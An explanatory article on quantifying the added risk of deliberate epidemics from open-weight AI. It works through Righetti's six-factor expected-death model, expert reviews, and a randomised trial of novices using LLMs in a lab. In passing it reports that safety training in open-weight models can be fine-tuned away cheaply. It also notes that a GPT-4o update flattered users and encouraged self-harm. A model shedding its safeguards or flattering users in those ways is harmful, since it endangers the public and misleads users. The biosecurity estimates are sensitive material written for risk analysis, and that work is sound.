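# Estimating the expected cost of bioattacks enabled by open-weight AI, and weighing it against routine harms

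## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the benefits into four kinds: outside scrutiny of the models, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of the power that AI confers. Criminals also benefit, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

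Those benefits and harms occur every day. A capable model might also help someone start an epidemic that they could not have started alone. Such an attack may never happen, and it is unlikely in any one year, but it could kill millions of people. Should a developer publish a model's weights if doing so brings large, ordinary benefits and harms and also adds a small yearly chance of a catastrophe?

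Companies disagree publicly about the answer. In July 2026 more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged "real and distinct risks" in a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Neither position settles how large the danger is or how to weigh it against routine harms. Answering those questions takes some vocabulary from risk analysis and a little arithmetic.

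### What publishing the weights gives away

Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how a model turns input into output. A closed model's weights stay on the company's computers. Users send requests over the internet, and the company can screen the requests, watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper. Some companies control every interaction with the helper, he said, while an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home."

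*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data, and often the full code. Outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, so calling such models "open source", as people often do, overstates how open they are. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights are the part an attacker needs.

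Some safeguards on an AI model are separate programs that run around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Anyone who runs a private copy can leave these out, and Casper and colleagues call disabling them trivial. Other safeguards are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can reverse that. *Public Safety*, a 2024 assessment by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Developers have since worked on more resistant training methods, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, developers can make tampering harder but cannot prevent it.

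A licence offers little more protection. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models, because running and fine-tuning them takes a good deal of computing power and skill. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. These requirements limit misuse less than they seem to, since one person who strips the safeguards can pass the altered copy to everyone else.

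A release is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues contrast two decisions by OpenAI in 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It later published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it. Hosting sites can delete a model, and in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider this a significant barrier for casual users. Determined users can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere.

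A developer can postpone releasing a model's weights but cannot undo a release. An estimate of the harm from a release should therefore include later years, when attackers may combine the same weights with better tools, and it has to be made before the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly concludes that everything done before release matters more because the developer can't monitor or influence the copies afterward.

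### Expected cost

The expected cost of a danger is the sum of all the losses it might cause, each multiplied by its probability. If the possible losses in a year are L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₙ, and their probabilities p₁ to pₙ add up to 1, then:

expected cost = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … + pₙ × Lₙ

One of the outcomes is usually that nothing happens, which has a loss of zero. Analysts can measure losses in money or in lives, and measuring them in lives gives expected deaths per year.

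Two very different dangers can have the same expected cost. A danger that kills exactly 14,000 people every year has an expected cost of 1 × 14,000 = 14,000 deaths a year. A danger that has a 1% chance each year of killing 1.4 million people, and otherwise kills nobody, also has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,400,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 14,000 deaths a year.

| | Certain loss of 14,000 a year | 1% yearly chance of 1.4 million |
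|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Most likely number of deaths in a year | 14,000 | 0 |
| Deaths in the worst possible year | 14,000 | 1.4 million |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) | 0 | about 139,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a death | none | about 90% |
| Chance of a century without a death | none | about 37% |

The last two rows assume that each year's chance is independent of the others. No year in the right-hand column has 14,000 deaths. That figure is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast of next year's toll, so a year without an attack doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

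A society can also plan for the certain loss. Hospitals know how many beds it takes up, and insurers can price it. The rare loss would happen all at once and might overwhelm the institutions meant to deal with it, after decades in which spending on those institutions looked like waste.

Perhaps the most important difference is how easily we can learn whether a safety measure works. Suppose a new measure cuts each danger by a quarter. In the first case, 3,500 fewer people die the following year, and anyone can see that the measure worked. In the second, the yearly chance of disaster falls from 1% to 0.75%, and nobody can see the change, because the year would probably have passed without a disaster even if the measure were useless.

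Expected cost accounts for both the probability and the size of a loss, which two simpler and common ways of judging a danger do not. Someone who looks only at the most likely outcome would count a rare loss as zero, and would still do so if its yearly chance rose to 40%. Someone who looks only at the worst case would treat a 1% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance of the same disaster alike. Whether two dangers with equal expected costs deserve equal effort is a moral question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

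The same calculation works with more outcomes. In an invented example, each year there is a 2% chance of an outbreak that kills 20,000 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 10 million. The smaller outbreak is twenty times as likely, but it contributes only 400 expected deaths a year, compared with 10,000 from the larger. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare extremes account for much or most of its average.

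### Probability where nothing has been counted

An analyst can estimate the probability of fraud or burglary by counting past cases, but there are none to count for an epidemic that an individual starts on purpose. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), the most detailed public attempt to quantify this danger, notes that a successful deliberate release of this kind has no precedent. The probability of such an attack is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is, given the evidence, that it will happen. Someone who puts it at 1% this year is as confident of an attack as they would be of drawing the only black ball at random from an urn of 100 balls.

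Righetti bases such beliefs on case studies of past plots, comparisons with better-documented behaviour, interviews with specialists, and surveys of biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The results come with a 90% credible interval, the range in which an estimator places the true value with 90% probability. A wider interval reflects more uncertainty, though a narrow one may only mean that the estimator is overconfident.

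Someone who is unsure of the probability can still compute an expected cost. If they think a yearly chance of 0.1% and one of 1.9% are equally likely, they should use the average, 1%. Nearly all of that average comes from the higher figure, so a serious worry that the risk is large raises the expected cost even for someone who suspects it is small.

The objection that these numbers are guesses has some force. Righetti cites two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Such disagreements are very slow to resolve through experience. The probability of ten years without an attack is about 90% if the true yearly chance of one is 1%, and about 99% if it is 0.1%. A decade without an attack therefore favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1, although the two estimates differ tenfold.

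A developer who publishes weights without estimating the danger still acts as though it were small enough to accept. Righetti argues for writing down an estimate because a number is clearer than the vague predictions common in writing on terrorism, and because breaking the estimate into parts lets experts find the assumption they disagree on.

### Capability, hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between capability, hazard and risk, which public discussion of AI and biology often conflates. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a capability as what a person or system can do, and how well, under specific conditions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes from safety engineering. A model that can answer hard questions about viruses has a capability, and that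 capability is a hazard because someone might use it to hurt people. The size of the risk depends on many factors outside the model.

Developers mostly measure capabilities. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on questions about practical laboratory biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The result indicates how close open models had come to closed ones, but not how likely an epidemic is, because a test score is not the probability of an event outside the test. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

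To get from a capability score to an estimate of risk, an analyst has to add facts about people and institutions. Righetti poses the problem with a hypothetical trial in which an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a dangerous laboratory task. How much this raises the chance of a major epidemic depends on how many people would want to cause one, how many of them the police or other obstacles would stop, and how far the disease would spread if someone succeeded. Tse and colleagues similarly treat capability as one of four dimensions of risk, along with the source of the threat, the setting in which people use the model, and the resilience of society. The same score can therefore correspond to different levels of risk. A closed model whose developer monitors its users is less dangerous than an open-weight model of equal ability, and either is less dangerous in a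 country that detects outbreaks early.

### The added risk, and why the models concentrate on contagious disease

Some risk of a deliberate epidemic exists whether or not a developer publishes anything. This is the baseline risk, and a decision about AI should turn on the difference between the expected cost with the AI capability or release in question and the expected cost without it. (For a single release the usual term is marginal risk, measured against what existing models and other tools already make possible.)

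Relative increases in risk can mislead. Suppose an epidemic would kill a million people. Doubling its yearly chance from 0.01% to 0.02% adds 100 expected deaths a year. Raising it from 5% to 6% is a smaller relative increase but adds 10,000.

The same reasoning determines which attackers to model. An AI system adds little to the chances of someone who would probably succeed without it. Righetti therefore studies individuals and groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, since they are among the least able to carry out such an attack today and so have the most to gain from help.

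The kind of attack they attempt also matters. A poison or non-contagious germ harms only the people it reaches directly, but a contagious disease spreads from each victim to others, so a small group with few resources can do great harm. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, according to a count Righetti cites, and most of those attacks used non-contagious agents. For such attacks to reach 1,000 expected deaths a year, more than ten a year would each have to kill more than a hundred people, and Righetti expects that society would strengthen its defences after the first few. Contagious disease could reach that figure much more easily. Righetti uses a study of past outbreaks to put the average number of deaths in an epidemic at 300,000. Raising the yearly chance of one such epidemic by half a percentage point would therefore add 0.005 × 300,000,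 or 1,500, expected deaths a year.

That example assumes that a deliberate epidemic would be about as large as past ones. Righetti considers this a reasonable starting point, but nobody has a case to check it against. A non-contagious agent released in bulk over a city might kill on a similar scale, though Righetti judges that lone individuals could not carry out such an attack because it would plausibly require industrial production. The calculation excludes these attacks, as well as states, larger terrorist groups and chemical weapons, so Righetti suggests reading the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems that reach a given level of capability.

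## Building the estimate: attackers, success, spread and deaths

Most quantitative estimates of deliberate harm multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

If there are ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of killing 5,000 people, the expected toll is 10 × 0.02 × 5,000 = 1,000 deaths a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to each way of attacking, with and without AI assistance, and adds up the differences to get the harm that AI adds. AI can raise any of the three numbers, since more people may try, a larger share of them may succeed, and each success may do more damage.

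Since nobody can count any of the three for a deliberate epidemic, Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, splits them into six quantities, some of which can draw on evidence from elsewhere:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people of a given type who could afford the equipment.
- L is laboratory success, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody trying to stop them.
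- O is operational success, the share of those people who would also get past the obstacles of the real world.
- R is the attempt rate, the number per million who would seriously try in a given year.
- E is the chance of take-off, meaning that a released virus goes on to kill more than 10,000 people.
- D is the average number of deaths if it does.

A and R together give the number of attempts; L, O and E give the chance of success; and D gives the harm. It helps to start with A × L × O, the number of people who could carry out such an attack if they wanted to. Multiplying by R gives the expected number of attacks a year. When that number is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one attack, so the two are interchangeable here.

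### Where the six numbers come from

Skill varies too much for a single average to be useful, so the model has separate values of A, L, O and R for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" from here on), and other working-age adults.

The number of people is the easiest of the six to estimate. For the PhDs, Righetti starts with the roughly 2,600 relevant doctorates that US universities award each year, then multiplies by 16 to include earlier years, by 0.6 to exclude people who could not afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to extend the count from the United States to the world. The first multiplier is 16, although a working life covers about 45 graduating classes, because the older classes were smaller and their skills have dated. The product is about 87,000, which Righetti rounds to 100,000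 and then raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. The same method gives about 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a PhD biologist would struggle to make a virus outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could do it. In the only earlier published estimate, a panel of 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices 0% to 5%. Righetti settles on 20% for the PhDs, 1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else.

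These rates depend heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that of those who put in one month's work, 32% would still be at it after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year, so that roughly half drop out each time the period doubles. In a separate survey of experts and superforecasters, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Putting the two together gives an overall rate:

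0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

The 0.16 is the share of people who give up between three and six months, the first 0.08 is the share who give up between six months and a year, and the last is the share who carry on longer. More than half of the 1% (63% by Righetti's own calculation) comes from the small minority who persist for a year. An AI system that helped only these people would miss most of those who might try, so Righetti concludes that AI would have to get novices to succeed within three to six months to raise the overall rate by much.

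Operational success (O) covers what a laboratory trial leaves out, including suppliers' checks on orders, detection by the police, and the release itself. One database records 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, of which 10 (21%) succeeded. That figure is probably too low for the model, which needs P(O | L), the chance of operational success given laboratory success, because people who have succeeded in the laboratory are likely to be more able and determined than most. Righetti adjusts for this by judgement rather than with a formal model, raising the estimates to 65% for the PhDs and 26% for the other two groups.

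The paper's summary table mislabels this row as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The text and detailed tables use 65% and 26% as success rates, and Righetti's figure of 22,000 capable PhDs can be reproduced only with a 65% success rate.

The attempt rate is the input with the least evidence, and the next section examines it. Righetti uses yearly rates of 0.3 per million for the PhDs, 0.03 per million for science graduates and 0.01 per million for others, counting anyone who puts in at least a month of effort as having made an attempt.

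For take-off, Righetti multiplies three rough judgements: a 40% chance that any design already known to science could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. Survey respondents split into two clusters over whether such designs exist, and Righetti gave their answers little weight. Righetti based the estimate largely on private conversations with experts, and withholds some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. That precaution is sensible, but it means outsiders can't properly check one of the six numbers.

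The average number of deaths is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. This is far above the 300,000 in the previous section's final example, because such averages depend on how an analyst treats the largest epidemics.

### The baseline, worked by hand

The table shows the estimates for a world without the AI capabilities in question. Brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Other adults |
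|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success (O) | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| People capable of an attack | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Attempts per million a year (R) | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

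Multiplying the last two rows gives the expected number of attacks a year from each group:

PhDs: 22,000 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0066

Science graduates: 100,000 × 0.03 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0030

Other adults: 49,000 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0005

The total is about 0.01, or a 1% chance of an attack each year. One attack in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 0.2%. Multiplying by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 5,000 expected deaths a year.

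In the baseline, the PhDs make up about one in eight of the capable people but account for about two thirds of the attacks, because Righetti assumes they are much more likely to try.

The table's figure of 100,000 doesn't match its inputs, since 20 million × 1% × 26% is 52,000. It would match an operational success rate of 50%, which Righetti's text gives for novices at one point. The figure for other adults has the same problem. Using 26% throughout makes little difference to the result, lowering the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to about 0.8%.

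Righetti's published results are lower than the hand calculation. They come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. The simulation gives 89,000 capable people, while the table's three groups add up to 171,000. It gives a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic instead of 0.2%, and 2,000 expected deaths a year instead of 5,000. The section after next explains the difference.

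The evidence constrains the simulation's estimates only loosely. The 90% credible intervals run from 0.02% to 1.4% for the annual chance of an epidemic and from 146 to 35,000 for expected deaths. Despite this uncertainty, Righetti judges that the baseline danger is real but much smaller than other public health priorities.

### Two scenarios with AI

Righetti then supposes that an AI system has passed two tests. In the first, the trial from the previous section, the system raises the share of science graduates who complete a laboratory task, here within three months, by ten percentage points. In the second, a planning exercise, science graduates who use the system write attack plans that score an average of 7 out of 9 with judges appointed by the US national security community. (Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.) Both results are hypothetical, and the estimate assumes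 that nobody adds new safeguards in response.

A more severe scenario adds virus discovery, in which a team of experts uses AI or other tools to produce a design that most of the judges consider likely to cause an outbreak comparable to Covid-19.

| | Baseline | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps with virus discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success, PhDs | 20% | 40% | 40% |
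| Laboratory success, science graduates | 1% | 11% | 11% |
| Laboratory success, other adults | about 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Attempts per million, PhDs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attempts per million, science graduates | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Attempts per million, other adults | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of take-off | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Average deaths after take-off | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
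| Capable people (simulated) | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (simulated) | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Expected deaths a year (simulated) | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |

(The baseline rate for other adults is the same 0.05% as before, which Righetti rounds up in the scenario tables.)

Of these changes, only the rise from 1% to 11% among science graduates follows directly from a test result. The others are judgements about what else would probably change. A system that could teach novices would presumably help experts too, so laboratory success among the PhDs doubles. People may also be more willing to try something once they hear it has become easier, so the attempt rate doubles in the two less expert groups.

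Operational success stays the same, even though one of the tests is about planning, because Righetti expects two effects to roughly cancel out. AI improves people's plans, but those who need AI to reach the required laboratory skill are less able than the few who would have managed without it, and would make more mistakes without its help.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because almost all the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely attempt attacks. Multiplying the revised point values by hand gives about 0.012 attacks a year from PhDs, 0.034 from science graduates and 0.010 from other adults. The PhDs' share of the danger falls from about two thirds at baseline to about a fifth.

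Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion. The 90% credible interval for the new total is about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths.

Virus discovery nearly quadruples expected deaths, mostly because it makes the average epidemic four times as deadly. The number of capable people and their willingness to try don't change, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. An assessment based only on the probability of an attack would therefore show hardly any difference between the two scenarios.

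### Why two changes together do more than their sum

The six quantities multiply, so an increase in one makes a change in another matter more. For science graduates in the first AI scenario, AI makes 11 times as many people capable of an attack and doubles the share of them willing to try, so attacks become 22 times as frequent. An analyst who added the two increases instead would expect attacks to become only 12 times as frequent (the original level, plus 10 times that level from capability, plus one times that level from willingness).

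Righetti tests this by varying the numbers for science graduates alone. If their laboratory success rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their attempt rate rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

A laboratory trial can measure only the rise in capability. If AI also makes an attack more attractive to people who would not otherwise have considered one, even a perfectly run trial will understate the danger. Because the six quantities are multiplied together, a safety measure that halves any one of them halves the risk, and two independent measures that each halve the risk cut it to a quarter.

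### What eleven reviewers thought

This estimate relies heavily on judgement, so it needs to be checked against other people's. In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to go through the model and fill in their own numbers. Righetti chose specialists in biosecurity, terrorism research, statistics and AI for biology who had published differing views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their earlier answers.

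Each reviewer gave a low and a high estimate for every quantity, saw the result the model calculated from them, and then gave a final estimate, which could differ from that result. Reviewers also read a summary of one another's reasons and could revise. The table gives the medians of their final estimates.

| | Righetti | All eleven reviewers | The six specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
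| Yearly chance, AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths, AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

Righetti describes the medians as similar to the paper's own estimates, which is fair for the totals. They differ more on the increase, which matters most for a decision about AI. Subtracting one median from the other gives 12,000 extra deaths a year for Righetti, 6,000 for the whole group and only 2,000 for the specialists. The last two figures are rough, because the difference between two medians need not be the increase that a typical reviewer had in mind. With virus discovery added, the specialists' median rises to 68,000, above Righetti's 52,000. The specialists seem to have worried less about more people being able to make known viruses, and more about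 somebody finding a worse one.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because every reviewer had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before answering, and people who have just seen a number tend to give answers close to it. Righetti acknowledges this and describes it as a trade-off, with reviewers better informed but less independent. The medians also hide much disagreement. For several quantities, some reviewers' "90% certain" ranges did not overlap, so at least one of those ranges must have been wrong.

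The reviewers also became less certain the further they went along the chain, because each step adds its own uncertainty to that of the steps before it. Their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand for expected deaths.

### What the model leaves out, and two other methods

The model leaves out states, larger groups, non-contagious agents, laboratory accidents, theft of existing stocks, and threats to use a weapon. The headline results also count only deaths, not illness, lost schooling or economic damage. These omissions make the figures too low as a measure of total biological risk, but the estimate for lone attackers could be too high or too low.

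Other researchers have also estimated harm by multiplying factors together, but in different ways. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) ask an AI model for instructions, break its answer into steps, and estimate each step's chance of being right by comparing it with similar statements of known difficulty. They multiply these chances together, then multiply the result by the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same weapon and by a yearly number of attempts.

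Unlike Righetti, Kim and Potluri scored a real open-weight model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3 with weakened safeguards. They gave its instructions for one chemical weapon a 0.82% chance of working. Past attacks with that weapon caused an average of 2,315 casualties, including injuries, so they expect about 19 casualties per attempt. They assume 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders in an FBI count for 2017, which gives 568 expected casualties a year in the United States.

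That last step is hard to defend, because it treats every mass murderer as someone who would try to build a chemical weapon. If Righetti's attempt rates apply to everyone in the three groups, whether capable or not, they imply between two and three serious attempts to start an epidemic each year worldwide. The success rates are shaky too. For a bacterial weapon, the method gave a 1.2% chance of success, while two raters with PhD-level training put it at 16.5%. Kim and Potluri say the scores should count only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The method also bases its casualty figures on past attacks with non-contagious weapons, so it cannot estimate deaths from an epidemic, which account for nearly all of Righetti's expected deaths. It may be more useful for comparing two versions of a model, since errors in the attempt rate and the casualty figures affect both versions equally.

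*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), proposes a general procedure. Analysts choose a set of attack scenarios, break each into measurable quantities, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how a given score would change each quantity, and combine the answers by simulation. The link to indicators is the main difference from Righetti's approach, which estimates the risk at one hypothetical level of capability. A full mapping from scores to risk would let analysts update the estimate each time a developer tested a new model.

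So far, Murray and colleagues have tried the procedure mainly on cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide some data. Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to biology as well, hoping to find a level of expected harm that could serve as a common limit for AI companies. They concluded that the evidence on biological attacks was too limited to support any specific number.

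## What AI changes: an attacker's skill and the number who try

AI could change several of the six quantities in Righetti's model, but most of the argument is about how many people have the skill to make a virus and how many would try. Researchers can study skill by comparing how people perform on laboratory tasks with and without an AI model. No experiment can count would-be attackers, so estimates of the attempt rate rely on history and analogy.

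### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on skill comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The LLMs ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

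Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Staff taught the participants laboratory safety and the basics of using an LLM, but no biology. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the main outcome was how many participants finished all three. The assessors did not know who had used an LLM.

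Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished. In a survey before the trial, experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, wrote in a commentary for the research organisation METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

The LLM users did better on smaller measures. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the people without LLMs, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the LLM users completed 21 of them.

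Because the data were so sparse, they also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that an LLM multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (the LLM lowers the chance) to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison, because researchers who have already seen the data can choose among many ways to analyze it. But several alternative statistical models gave similar pooled estimates, which is somewhat reassuring.

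### What the trial rules out

The trial did not show that LLMs make no difference. With about 76 people in each group and only 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (The upper end is the same as for the pooled estimate, by coincidence.)

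A standard calculation from the raw counts gives a 95% interval for the LLMs' effect on the success rate, from about 10 percentage points lower to about 7 points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that, under these conditions, mid-2025 models did not give novices the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, let alone the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected. It cannot exclude a doubling, from 6.6% to 13%, because a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

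The study's conditions made success easier than in a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. But the 39 four-hour sessions totaled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and Righetti attributes more than half of science graduates' successes to people who keep at it for a year. A tool that gets people further in eight weeks might raise the number who finish in a year, or it might only bring them sooner to the step where nearly everyone gets stuck.

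The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants four days before the trial ended, and developers have since released several more generations. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models can do.

How fast the result goes out of date depends on why the LLM users failed. A more knowledgeable model would help a lot if the obstacle was bad advice, but little if it was a lack of hands-on skill. There is evidence for both. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text. But the LLMs also recommended wrong materials and generated wrong genetic sequences. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to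 Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, later reviewed the participants' transcripts. They found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

Bad advice from the models is the part of the problem most likely to have shrunk since 2025, but how novices use the models may change more slowly. Two in five LLM users never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used the LLMs most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

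In the METR commentary, Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and the main difficulty was finding people able to run it. Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can roll back, which excludes open-weight models.

### Written tests and the developers' own judgements

Written tests give a very different impression of what AI can do. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen virologists who took portions of it averaged 22%. The best model in the original study scored 43.8%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), and the latest models score 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Novices with an LLM's help scored 28%, better than the virologists but far below the latest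 models on their own.

That last comparison suggests that much of the benefit is lost when novices use the model. They may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, whereas specialists write test questions in precise technical language. Chan and colleagues also describe a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study. Still, the figures of 4.16 for computer-based tasks and 1.42 for laboratory work fit their conclusion that AI has so far helped mainly with digital work.

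Specialists disagree about how long the difference will last. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people call some knowledge "tacit" only because they cannot hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience, whereas an LLM can. Chan and colleagues cite a similar analysis, according to which the trials understate the danger because current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus. This is evidence about the quality of the guidance, but not about how many novices could follow it, which the Active Site trial measured.

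Low scores on knowledge tests used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to turn a novice into one. Righetti notes in the METR commentary that models now beat experts on most such tests, so the scores can no longer help rule out danger.

The developers have reached a similar position. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. That December OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help. Transformer reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it applied the safeguards it reserves for this danger but said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift." In exercises that Google and Anthropic ran, models generally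 sped up experts but confused novices.

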